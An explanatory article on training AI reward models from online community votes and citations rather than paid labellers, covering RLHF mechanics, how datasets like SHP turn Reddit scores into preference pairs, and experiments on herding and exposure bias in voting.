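# Training AI on the judgements of online communities instead of paid labellers

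## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what a community would replace

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most readers can tell a better answer from a worse one. The judges are usually paid labellers, whom a developer or its contractor hires to compare outputs under written instructions. Hiring and managing them takes time and money. People on the internet also judge text unpaid and for their own reasons when they vote on forum answers, rate chatbot replies for volunteer projects or press the thumbs-up button in an app. These judgements become community feedback when a developer uses them as a training signal. Whether they can replace the judgements of paid labellers depends a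 good deal on what the labellers contribute to the whole procedure.

### The pipeline in four steps

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for training language models from human feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both teams started from a language model they had already fine-tuned to imitate human-written examples.

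The developer first takes a prompt, which may be a question or an instruction, and samples several responses to it from the model. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers who typed them into OpenAI's test interface, and the labellers wrote some more.

People then compare the responses. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and asked them to rank four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the rater preferred. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, and nine yield 36.

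In the third step the developer uses the pairs to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a score predicting which one people would prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, derives the standard version from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. Writing r(A) for the score of response A:

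P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted probability that a person would choose A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning by itself.

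Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the labeller in the example chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly move. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes A's score down and B's up, changing them more than four times as strongly as if the labeller had chosen A. The formula doesn't take into account who made the choice. It also doesn't separate error from taste. If raters split 82 to 18, the fitted score is the same whether the 18 were careless or wanted something else.

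In the last step, the model in training, called the policy, responds to new prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. No human reads these responses, so a limited number of comparisons can steer a large amount of training. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with human labels.

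Left alone, the policy would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so both teams subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(response) − β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy now produces it twenty times as often as the starting model did. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 1.4. A response that scores 1.6 and has become no more likely than before would have a higher net reward. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text on which they trained the reward model.

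For the same reason, developers want on-policy data, meaning judgements of outputs from the model being trained rather than text from elsewhere. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, also accepts outputs from the current family of models as on-policy, and admits that the need for such data "is not well documented". But he cites research in its favour and points to Llama 2 and the early versions of Claude, whose developers ran several rounds of RLHF.

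On OpenAI's chosen measure, the preferences of its own labellers, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training recipes have since added more stages. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 in which instruction tuning is followed by training on about a million preference pairs, then by a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was trained at large scale on checkable problems before a final stage that also used general preference reward models. Programs can check the answers to such problems, but human judgement still bears on whether an answer is clear, useful or in good taste. AI systems now supply some of that judgement too, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

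### What else changes with the raters

In principle, a community would take over only the comparisons. Sampling, fitting and optimising could stay the same, because the reward model requires only labelled pairs. In practice, the community usually supplies the text being compared as well. The clearest example is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built from votes on Reddit. It contains 385,000 pairs of replies to questions in 18 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums).

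Replacing labellers with a community also changes who picks the prompts. OpenAI shaped its own mix by removing near-duplicates, taking no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and asking labellers to write the kinds of instruction that customers were not yet sending. Nearly 46 per cent of the prompts in its reward model data asked the model to generate something, such as a story. Forum members ask what they like, and the posts in SHP include questions about baking, engineering, the law and sick pets. The Stanford team chose the subreddits and dropped any post with a score below 10, so voters helped to select the questions as well as the answers.

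The responses change as well. People wrote every reply in SHP, so none of the data are on-policy for any language model. This weakens the drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. In the paid pipeline, the penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text that the labellers compared. With a reward model fitted to forum replies, a policy can stay close to its starting model and still produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers can narrow this gap by first training the starting model to imitate forum replies, but the resulting model will write like a forum user.

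However, data from a community does not always include the community's judgements. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 filtered Reddit posts as prompts, then hired labellers to compare the summaries. Their work therefore relied on paid judgements, even though Reddit users wrote all the source text.

Perhaps the largest change is to the question raters answer. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and answered their queries in a shared chat room. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A developer who hires raters can change the question from one week to the next, but cannot do so for votes cast years ago. Those voters were not answering a set question. An upvote shows approval of one comment, for whatever reason the voter had, and researchers construct the comparisons between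 comments afterwards. The Stanford team reads its labels as judgements of helpfulness, and it picked subreddits where that reading is plausible. It also warns that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that their paid labellers had not written the prompts and could mistake what a user wanted. They claim only to have aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Misreading the request is less likely when the person who made it also judges the answer. But Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, whether those who write prompts should label the responses at all, since people tend to reward agreement with themselves.

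### Where unpaid judgements come from

Three sources supply nearly all community feedback, and they differ on exactly these points.

A vote archive is a forum's stored posts, replies and scores, collected before anyone planned to train on them. SHP comes from one. A volunteer rating project is a site or campaign where unpaid people knowingly rate AI outputs. One example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, fits the definition less well because people also wrote the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents the project's public dataset of 161,443 human-written messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings.

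A user reaction is a signal left by someone using a deployed system, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a return visit. Some products ask users to compare outputs. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request. According to Lambert, companies of this kind fine-tune their models on which picture the user picks. A lone thumbs-up marks one response as good without comparing it to another, so it does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula without further work, although some training algorithms accept such one-sided labels directly. Developers may also use reactions only to evaluate a model, not to train it.

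| Source | Who chooses the prompts | Who wrote the responses | What the rater answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labellers | The developer, largely from customers' requests | The model in training or a close relative | Which response is better, under written instructions |
| Vote archive | Forum members | Forum members | No set question; approval or disapproval of one reply |
| Volunteer rating project | Usually the volunteers | AI systems, or in OpenAssistant people | The question that the project puts to them |
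| User reaction | The user | The deployed system | Whether a response pleased or helped, or which of several did so most |

User reactions therefore come closest to on-policy data, since users are reacting to what the developer's own system has just produced. Vote archives are furthest from it. How close volunteer projects come depends on whose models the volunteers see.

### Communities and platforms

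Some of these sources are communities only in a loose sense. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on involving such groups in machine learning, defines an online community as a space where members gather around a shared identity and a set of norms. A platform provides the infrastructure for gathering but need not foster a shared identity or norms. By this definition, ChatGPT's users are not a community, but OpenAI's Developer Community, a forum where programmers help one another, is. So are the volunteers who play Foldit, an online game that contributes to research on protein folding. Workers on crowdsourcing sites typically are not, because they work alone and on short tasks, even when a task looks just like one a Foldit player would do.

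Much of what is called community feedback comes from a platform's users in this sense. This includes every thumbs-up in a chat app and, very probably, most votes on a site that anyone can visit once to compare two models. Subreddits are a mixed case. r/AskHistorians, the history forum in SHP, has strict moderators and expects answers to cite sources, so its norms are about as clear as any online. But a Reddit score combines all upvotes and downvotes into a single total, so a vote from a regular who knows the rules counts as much as one from a passer-by who found the answer funny. SHP then pools 18 such forums in one dataset.

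Zent and colleagues value communities because members have a stake in the outcome and have ways to argue out a disagreement and settle on a rule. Votes from a platform's users record how many people liked something. These votes may be enough to train a useful reward model, but the model would reflect what was popular among those who happened to vote, and it would lack the authority of a rule that a group had debated and adopted.

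### Three things that "substitute" can mean

Proposals to replace paid labels with community feedback conflate at least three aims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The most ambitious option is to replace paid labels entirely. Experiments have shown that a model can be trained on votes. *VPO* (2024) uses Reddit vote scores from SHP to compute how strongly a model should favour one reply over another, and tests this on two language models of 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes ready-made pairs of preferred and rejected replies from four of the same subreddits, those on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Showing that votes can replace labellers would require training the same model on each kind of label and judging both results by a standard that favours neither. Choosing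 the judges is difficult because paid labellers and forum members may each prefer the model that learned from people like themselves.

A more modest aim is to train the reward model on community votes first and then on a smaller set of paid comparisons. The votes would teach it roughly what people like, and the paid comparisons would correct it on the developer's own prompts and outputs. Even biased, off-policy votes would be useful if they let the developer buy fewer comparisons for the same quality. The Stanford team came close to this approach with its own reward models, SteamSHP, but did not test it. The team fine-tuned them on SHP mixed with the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between machine-written replies from the AI company Anthropic. Because the two datasets were mixed, we can't tell from SteamSHP how many paid labels an earlier round of training on votes would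 have saved.

Finally, community feedback can supply labels where no paid set exists, as is often the case. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was in English, whereas OpenAssistant's contributors covered 35 languages. Commercial preference data often stays private, and collecting new data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so Lambert finds that many new teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. Votes would help these teams if they worked better than whatever the teams would otherwise have used, even if they fell short of paid labels. That could be fairly easy in a language or specialist field that existing reward models handle badly.

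## How votes are turned into training comparisons

A forum thread holds a post, some replies and a score for each reply. To get preference pairs from it, a developer uses the post as the prompt, takes two replies as responses and decides which one people preferred. The reply with the higher score seems the obvious choice. On Reddit, every reply starts at 1, gains a point for each upvote and loses one for each downvote.

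A reply's score also depends on how many people saw it. Early replies are on the page for longer, so more voters see them, which is a form of exposure bias. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that in mental health support forums on Reddit, the earliest comments drew more upvotes than later ones despite being of lower quality.

### The timestamp rule

SHP, the Stanford dataset, avoids this problem by using the order in which replies were posted. A reply counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other one and still has the higher score. Suppose a thread has three replies: A, posted at 9:00, has a score of 40; B, posted at 10:00, has 55; and C, posted at 11:00, has 12.

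| Pair | Higher score | Later reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | Keep, with B preferred |
| A and C | A | C | Discard |
| B and C | B | C | Discard |

B overtook A after starting an hour behind, so longer exposure can't explain its lead. Longer exposure could explain why A and B both outscored C. If 1,000 people had read A, 700 had read B and only 150 had read C, the scores would come to about 4 points per hundred readers for A, 7.9 for B and 8 for C, which would make C the best-liked reply. Reddit's scores come without reader counts, so nobody can calculate these rates for a real thread. But as long as A had at least as many readers as B, B's rate is higher than A's.

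(Stanford's documentation gets the rule backwards in one line. Its introduction, and the data field that records the delay between the two replies, both confirm that the preferred reply is the later one.)

Under this rule, therefore, a head start can't explain why a reply won. The rule doesn't prevent herding, because Reddit voters can see the current score before they vote, and the Stanford team warns that people voting independently might have produced different labels. It also depends on earlier replies having had more readers. That may not be true where a forum shows the newest replies first, or where a thread becomes popular late and most visitors read only the replies at the top by then.

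The rule discards much of the data. If scores had nothing to do with posting time, it would discard half of all pairs, and because early replies tend to score higher, it must discard more than that. The loss is also uneven. The first reply in a thread can never be the preferred one, because the preferred reply must be the later of the two, and for the same reason the last reply can never be the rejected one. An excellent first reply that keeps the top score therefore contributes no pairs. If quick replies differ visibly from slow ones, for instance by being shorter, a reward model could learn to favour the features of later replies.

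Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the SHP team started from those and searched for 25 posts similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. It excluded edited posts, as well as replies by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. Every reply also needed a score of at least 2, so both replies in a pair had some approval, and SHP contains no answers that the forum voted down for a reward model to learn from.

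The team used at most 50 replies per post to keep busy threads from dominating the data, since even 50 replies make 1,225 possible pairs. The forums still contribute very unequally. Those on engineering, cooking and baking, together with r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, supply 53 per cent of the pairs, while r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1 per cent. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and has more than a million entries.

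### Random pairs

A developer can also ignore timing and rely on the volume of data. For *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They randomly selected two answers to the same question and labelled the one with the higher score, upvotes minus downvotes, as preferred. The person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted, which the team counted as one extra upvote. The asker's choice therefore carries no more weight than a stranger's vote, even though the asker is best placed to know whether the answer solved the problem.

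Wang and colleagues do not describe a correction for time. Without one, all three pairs in the example above would be eligible, including the two that the timestamp rule rejects.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error that exposure introduces. Suppose people would prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time, and exposure flips one label in five at random. The data would then show a preference of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. This is weaker but still favours the same answer, and with enough pairs a reward model can recover the preference. If the flips instead correlate with something in the text, more data makes the problem worse. A reward model's input includes an answer's length but not when it was posted, so if early answers are mostly short, the model will learn to reward brevity.

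The team worried about noise at first, so it used an existing reward model to score the pairs and removed those where that model disagreed with the votes. It then trained new models on the discarded pairs alone, and their preferences were nearly the opposite of the other models'. Wang and colleagues concluded that filtering mainly teaches a new model the old model's preferences, and argued that apparent contradictions in forum data should count as genuine human preferences. Their argument against filtering is good, but the reversed preferences don't show that the contradictions are genuine. Even if every vote had been random, the discarded pairs would have taught the opposite of what the old model had learned, because they were selected for disagreeing with it.

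### Matched pairs

An older technique, from research on what makes posts popular, falls between these two and compares only items that appeared at nearly the same time. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) set a maximum time window for each Reddit community and paired posts to keep the gap as small as possible. *Judging a book by its cover* (2021), on the effect of titles, allowed a gap of up to 30 minutes. For comments, *Talking to the crowd* (2015) ranked sets of ten made consecutively in the same thread.

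Matching allows the earlier item in a pair to win, so first replies are no longer excluded. However, it needs many items posted close together, and a 30-minute window would leave no pairs in the example thread. The earlier item also still has slightly longer to collect votes, which may matter in a thread where most votes arrive quickly.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to science in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using citations instead of votes. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a name that another research group uses for something different. Raw citation counts are even harder to compare than forum scores, because older papers have had longer to collect them and citations are far more common in some fields than in others. The team therefore paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar publication dates,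 and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. This produced 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, with 83 per cent of the pairs in physics. Each pair contains only the papers' titles and abstracts.

The training pairs match papers by field and year but don't control for who wrote them, and a famous name attracts readers much as an early timestamp does. To check whether their model had learned more than reputation, Tong and colleagues built a separate test set of 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. They also acknowledge that matching on date doesn't help a paper whose importance people recognise late, since it loses to a paper from the same year that was popular at once.

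### How large a lead should count

A lead of one vote could easily be chance, so most builders of these datasets set a minimum margin, though they measure it differently. SHP includes narrow wins, but Stanford suggests that developers keep only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. This rule would exclude B's 55-to-40 win over A. In Stanford's test on the cooking forum, training on the filtered set gave better predictions on all but the most lopsided pairs.

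A ratio alone can mislead. If one score must be at least double the other, 4 against 2 passes on a difference of two votes, while 400 against 250 fails on a difference of 150. *Judging a book by its cover* required both a doubled score and a gap of at least 20. Tong and colleagues required a gap of at least 8 citations that was also at least 30 per cent of the higher count. Under that rule, 26 citations against 18 would pass, but 100 against 75 would not.

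The size of the vote gap may not matter much. Wang and colleagues sorted their pairs by gap size and trained a model on each group. The model trained on pairs with a gap of only one or two votes scored about 4 to 6 points lower than the others on one benchmark and about 2 to 4 points higher on another. This doesn't quite contradict Stanford's advice, because Stanford was predicting votes on the same forum, whereas these benchmarks test judgements of machine-written answers. Most Stack Exchange answers also get fewer than ten upvotes, so a gap of two there may mean more than it would on a busy subreddit.

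Any cut-off still treats all the pairs above it alike. Vote-based preference optimisation, the method that *VPO* proposes, keeps the narrow wins and gives every pair a target probability in place of a bare label. Its example is an SHP thread in which a baker asks whether other people cut the sugar in recipes. Four of the replies scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. With bare labels, the win of 15 over 14 counts for as much as the win of 101 over 9. The method instead sets

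target probability that people prefer reply 1 = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

where v1 and v2 are the votes for the two replies and c is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a symmetrical guess about the share of people who would prefer reply 1 (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to c), treats each vote as an independent choice between the replies, and takes the mean of the updated distribution. The effect is the same as adding c imaginary votes to each side. For 101 against 9 the target is 0.91, and for 15 against 14 it is 0.52.

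The loss is smallest when the model's probability equals the target. With a target of 0.60, the two scores settle about 0.41 apart, because the sigmoid of 0.41 is 0.60. A label that records only which of the two was preferred is equivalent to a target of 1. No finite gap gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

With 5 votes against 3, the target is 6/10, or 0.60. With 500 against 300, it is 501/802, or about 0.62. The targets are nearly the same, even though two voters changing their minds would reverse the first result but not the second. The updated distribution's standard deviation reflects this difference, at about 0.15 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, but its mean does not. The researchers could have carried the uncertainty into training by drawing a random value from the distribution at each step, but they used the mean to keep training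 stable. Raising c to 10 would separate the targets further, to 0.54 and 0.62.

A more serious problem is that *VPO* puts SHP's net scores straight into the formula as if they were votes in a two-way contest, when people on Reddit vote on each reply separately and can upvote both. Because the scores are net, a reply with 14 upvotes and no downvotes counts the same as one with 60 upvotes and 46 downvotes. The timestamp rule protects the direction of a label but doesn't adjust its size for timing. B over A gets a target of 56/97, or 0.58, but B had an hour less than A to earn its 55 points, so the true preference is probably stronger.

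A reply can also win by a wide margin without clearly answering the question. In another thread, someone asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A reply telling the asker to google "human homunculus" scored 21, and one explaining how wet hair buffers the heat scored 9. The target is 0.69 in favour of the first reply, although the researchers describe it as attractive but not a clear answer.

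### Pairs of human answers

Pairs of human answers remain off-policy however carefully a developer handles time and margins, and a policy makes mistakes that forum members rarely make. *VPO* describes a model, trained on SHP with an earlier method, that was asked to label the sentiment of a tweet praising a paper. The model agreed that the paper was very good, then started complaining about jerks. A vote archive is unlikely to contain a pair of such a reply and a correct one-word answer, because people don't post classification exercises on cooking forums and forum members wouldn't answer one that way. Stanford recommends SHP as a complement to Anthropic's machine-written comparisons partly because the two kinds of text are so different.

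The citation pairs have the same problem at the next stage. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on abstracts by human scientists, then used it to score research ideas that another model had proposed. The ideas had no publication dates to match, so they prompted the judge to assume that both ideas in a comparison had appeared at the same time. Nobody had cited the ideas either, so there was no community verdict to check the scores against.

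## Field experiments and surveys on what votes measure and who casts them

Every method of building pairs from an archive assumes that final scores record what people preferred. Researchers can't check this from the archive alone, because a reply can score highly either because readers liked it or because it happened to get early upvotes. They can separate the two effects by casting some votes themselves, at random. A random vote is unrelated to the quality of the text, so any difference in later votes must come from the random vote.

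### What one random vote does

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report an experiment of this kind on a news site where readers could vote on each other's comments. Over five months they followed 101,281 comments and gave some a vote as soon as they appeared. According to a press report on the Brazilian site Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments got an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, which leaves about 95,000 for comparison.

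The first person to read a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first reader of an untouched comment. Comments with fake upvotes finished with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. Fake downvotes led some readers to downvote too, but more readers responded with upvotes, which cancelled the effect. MIT News reports that herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

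Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit. Every two minutes a program picked the newest post on the site and, after a random delay of up to an hour, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on a fast-rising post.

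| Experiment | Items | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site, comments | 101,281 | Final rating 25% higher | No lasting fall |
| Reddit, posts | 93,019 | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Reddit, comments | 96,486 | No reliable change in the average | Final score 37% lower |

According to Glenski and Weninger, the news site in the earlier experiment ranked comments only by time, so a fake vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's place on the page. On Reddit a vote changes both, because higher scores move an item up. The Reddit figures therefore combine herding with exposure bias, while the news site's figures come closer to measuring herding alone.

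The 37 per cent fall is the least reliable result in the table. The program was meant to choose each treatment with equal probability, so each of the three groups should have had about 32,000 comments, give or take a few hundred. They had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952, and chance can't explain differences of that size. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with the vote, for instance because users deleted them, the groups would no longer be comparable. The results for posts look sound, because the groups were nearly equal in size and the effects remained when the researchers left out the top-scoring 1 per cent.

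Reddit's published scores contain some noise. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier account of the post experiment, explains that Reddit blurred its upvote and downvote totals to hinder spammers, and in July 2014 replaced them with "a semi-accurate points system". This noise should matter only when two scores are close.

### What herding does to a reward model

Suppose two replies are equally good, but one gets a stray upvote early on. If that vote raises its final score by 25 per cent, the replies might finish at 50 and 40, and a label that records only the winner would mark the upvoted reply as better. If stray votes fall on replies at random, these false wins are unrelated to the text, and data from more threads will average them out.

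More votes on the same reply do not cancel out luck in the early votes, because later voters have seen what earlier ones did. In a blog post, Taylor (2013), one of the experiment's authors, calls this path dependence. Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows how extreme it can get. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After 10,000 draws the share of red balls barely moves, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. An observer might mistake a steady 80 per cent for a strong preference, when it came from luck in the first few draws. Forum voters also respond to the text, so real herding is much weaker than this.

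An archive records only one of the ways events could have turned out. In a 2006 experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts repeated the same process several times in an artificial music market. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, so if downloads had depended only on the songs, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in each one.

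The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. The gap between hits and flops was also wider than among independent visitors, and it grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads.

A reward model fitted to scores from such a market would learn correctly that the best songs beat the worst, but the labels for the songs in between would be much less reliable. Herding also widens margins, so two middling replies can finish far apart because one was ahead when most readers arrived. Minimum margins, which many builders of preference datasets use to remove chance wins, would therefore help less than they appear to, as would methods that turn the size of a lead into a target probability.

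Position on the page has a similar effect. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who had people rate the same posts in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, while ordering by popularity made the outcomes inconsistent from one run to the next. Popular Reddit posts can draw thousands of comments, but at the time of the voting experiment the site showed only the top 200 by default, so the rest had little chance to collect votes. The timestamp rule removes the benefit of a head start but can't make up for the votes a reply missed because it was buried. Collecting more threads helps only if the buried replies are similar to the visible ones.

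Asking voters is unlikely to reveal these influences. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

### Reception and quality

Even without herding or unequal exposure, a vote could measure something other than quality. The largest test of this is *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014), which analysed about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from four sites covering general news, political news, computer games and Korean pop music.

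The team first needed a way to turn upvotes and downvotes into one number. It asked 66 crowdworkers how they would feel if a comment of theirs received different combinations of up to 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The share of upvotes explained 92 per cent of the variation in their answers, upvotes minus downvotes explained 88 per cent, and the number of upvotes alone explained only 41 per cent. The share is therefore a good measure of how warmly authors would feel the community had received their comments. Net scores, which are all that Reddit archives provide, are nearly as good, at least for small numbers of votes.

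But upvotes were a weak guide to a comment's quality. The team also had crowdworkers read 171 comments, without the commenters' names, and label each as good or bad, where good meant that a reader would want to read it or that it added to the discussion. Ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and the share of upvotes explained 12 per cent of the variation in their verdicts.

The researchers then trained a simple model, in effect a crude reward model, to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words. Its predictions explained 25 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers' verdicts, about twice as much as the votes it was trained on. This is probably because the model was given only the text, so the effects of who wrote a comment and when averaged out as noise. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the model because the crowdworkers also saw only the text. Still, the result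 is direct evidence that a reward model can be better than its labels, and it supports the case for collecting many noisy votes.

A model that sees only text may escape the influence of an author's reputation on votes. Cheng and colleagues matched authors whose comments were about equally good, according to a text model, but had been received in opposite ways. On CNN's site, when authors had just been badly received, their later comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points below the model's estimate. A better text model might shrink that gap. More data will average out the rest only if unpopular authors write like everyone else. If they share a dialect or a political vocabulary, the reward model can learn to score it lower.

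Votes did not lead authors to write better either. The quality of an author's text fell after a bad reception and showed no consistent change after a good one. Authors also posted more often after bad receptions than after good ones, and they downvoted other people more in the following week. We therefore can't assume that years of voting have improved the text in an archive, or that every downvote in it is a judgement of the comment that received it.

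*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from 11 million Reddit posts. It compares authors who had a highly upvoted post with similar authors who did not, and finds that the first group's later posts scored 57 per cent higher than they otherwise would have. Removals of their posts by moderators also fell by 2.6 per cent. The higher scores could reflect better posts or a growing reputation, and the voting data can't show which. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they looked at the text itself. The fall in removals is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but it is small.

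### What earns approval on Reddit

If votes track something other than quality, a developer who trains on them needs to know what it is. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) looked for features of a post's wording that raised its chance of scoring in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. The study compared posts from the same subreddit and adjusted for the author's record and the time of posting.

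Readability had one of the largest effects. An increase of one standard deviation raised a post's odds of reaching the top quarter by 40 per cent, which would lift a one-in-four chance to about 32 per cent. A similar increase in the proportion of sentences that are questions cut the odds by 29 per cent, which would reduce a one-in-four chance to about 19 per cent. Posts that invited broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help. Toxic language lowered the odds by about 5 per cent, and hedging words such as "maybe" by about 3 per cent. New accounts had 6 per cent lower odds than established ones with otherwise similar posts.

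A developer would welcome some of these preferences, since chatbot users also want clear and civil answers. The penalty for hedging is more worrying because a truthful answer sometimes has to express uncertainty. The penalty is small, though, and the study covers posts that open threads, whereas SHP compares replies. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured feature, such as an attached picture, affects both the wording and the score.

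Adding training data from other forums can make a model worse at predicting which posts will score highly in a given forum. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on all 100 subreddits to pick out high-scoring posts, and a separate model for each subreddit. When shown a random pair of posts, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, the pooled model ranked them correctly about 65 per cent of the time. The separate models averaged 73 per cent, though each had far less training data. Their advantage was largest in forums with a distinctive way of writing, such as those for Dungeons & Dragons and horror stories, but the pooled model did better in some forums built around memes or pictures. A reward model trained on a mixture of forums will partly average out the differences in what their members value.

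Lambert and colleagues report that some moderators, especially in forums such as r/AskHistorians that value expertise, do not consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality. These moderators don't dispute that upvotes show what a community likes. Goyal and colleagues likewise treat scores as a measure of approval, and warn that communities may reward entertaining posts over informative ones.

Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, gave five Reddit moderators a tool that predicted how well the community would receive a post. The moderators found overlooked contributions by looking for posts with a good prediction but little engagement. A study of five moderators can't establish how common such posts are. The same check makes sense for developers, though, because a low score on a well-written reply may only mean that few people saw it.

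### A few voters and many votes

The votes in Cheng and colleagues' data came from 1.8 million users, who cast about 78 each on average. This average doesn't show how much users differed, and a small group of regulars can cast a large share of a forum's votes. Around half the comments received no votes, and only a tenth received ten or more.

A made-up forum shows what this costs. Suppose 100 regulars cast 500 votes each and 10,000 occasional visitors cast 5 each. The regulars are 1 per cent of the voters but cast half of the 100,000 votes. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many equally active people such a group is worth:

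effective number of voters = (total votes)² / (sum of the squares of each person's votes)

For this forum it gives 100,000² / (100 × 500² + 10,000 × 5²), or about 396. The votes of these 10,100 people are therefore roughly as good evidence of what the membership likes as votes from 396 people who take part equally. If everyone votes ten times as often, the figure is still 396. It rises only if more people vote or if the developer limits how much each person counts. Setting that limit requires knowing who cast each vote, which public archives of Reddit scores don't include.

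Cheng and colleagues found that on the politics, gaming and pop music sites, people who upvoted the same well-liked comment had often voted on one another's comments before. Upvotes from such a group are weaker evidence of general approval than the same number from strangers.

These circles form partly through the votes themselves. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, Das and Lavoie (2014) studied 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users and found that people went back to the subreddits where they had received votes and replies. In Cheng and colleagues' data, users whose comments got a middling reception were the most likely to leave. A forum's membership can thus drift towards people whose contributions it already rewards, and those people then vote on later posts. More votes from the same forum can't correct this self-selection, because the people who left no longer vote. An archive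 that covers many years may even make it harder to see, because it mixes the votes of quite different memberships.

### Which people are missing

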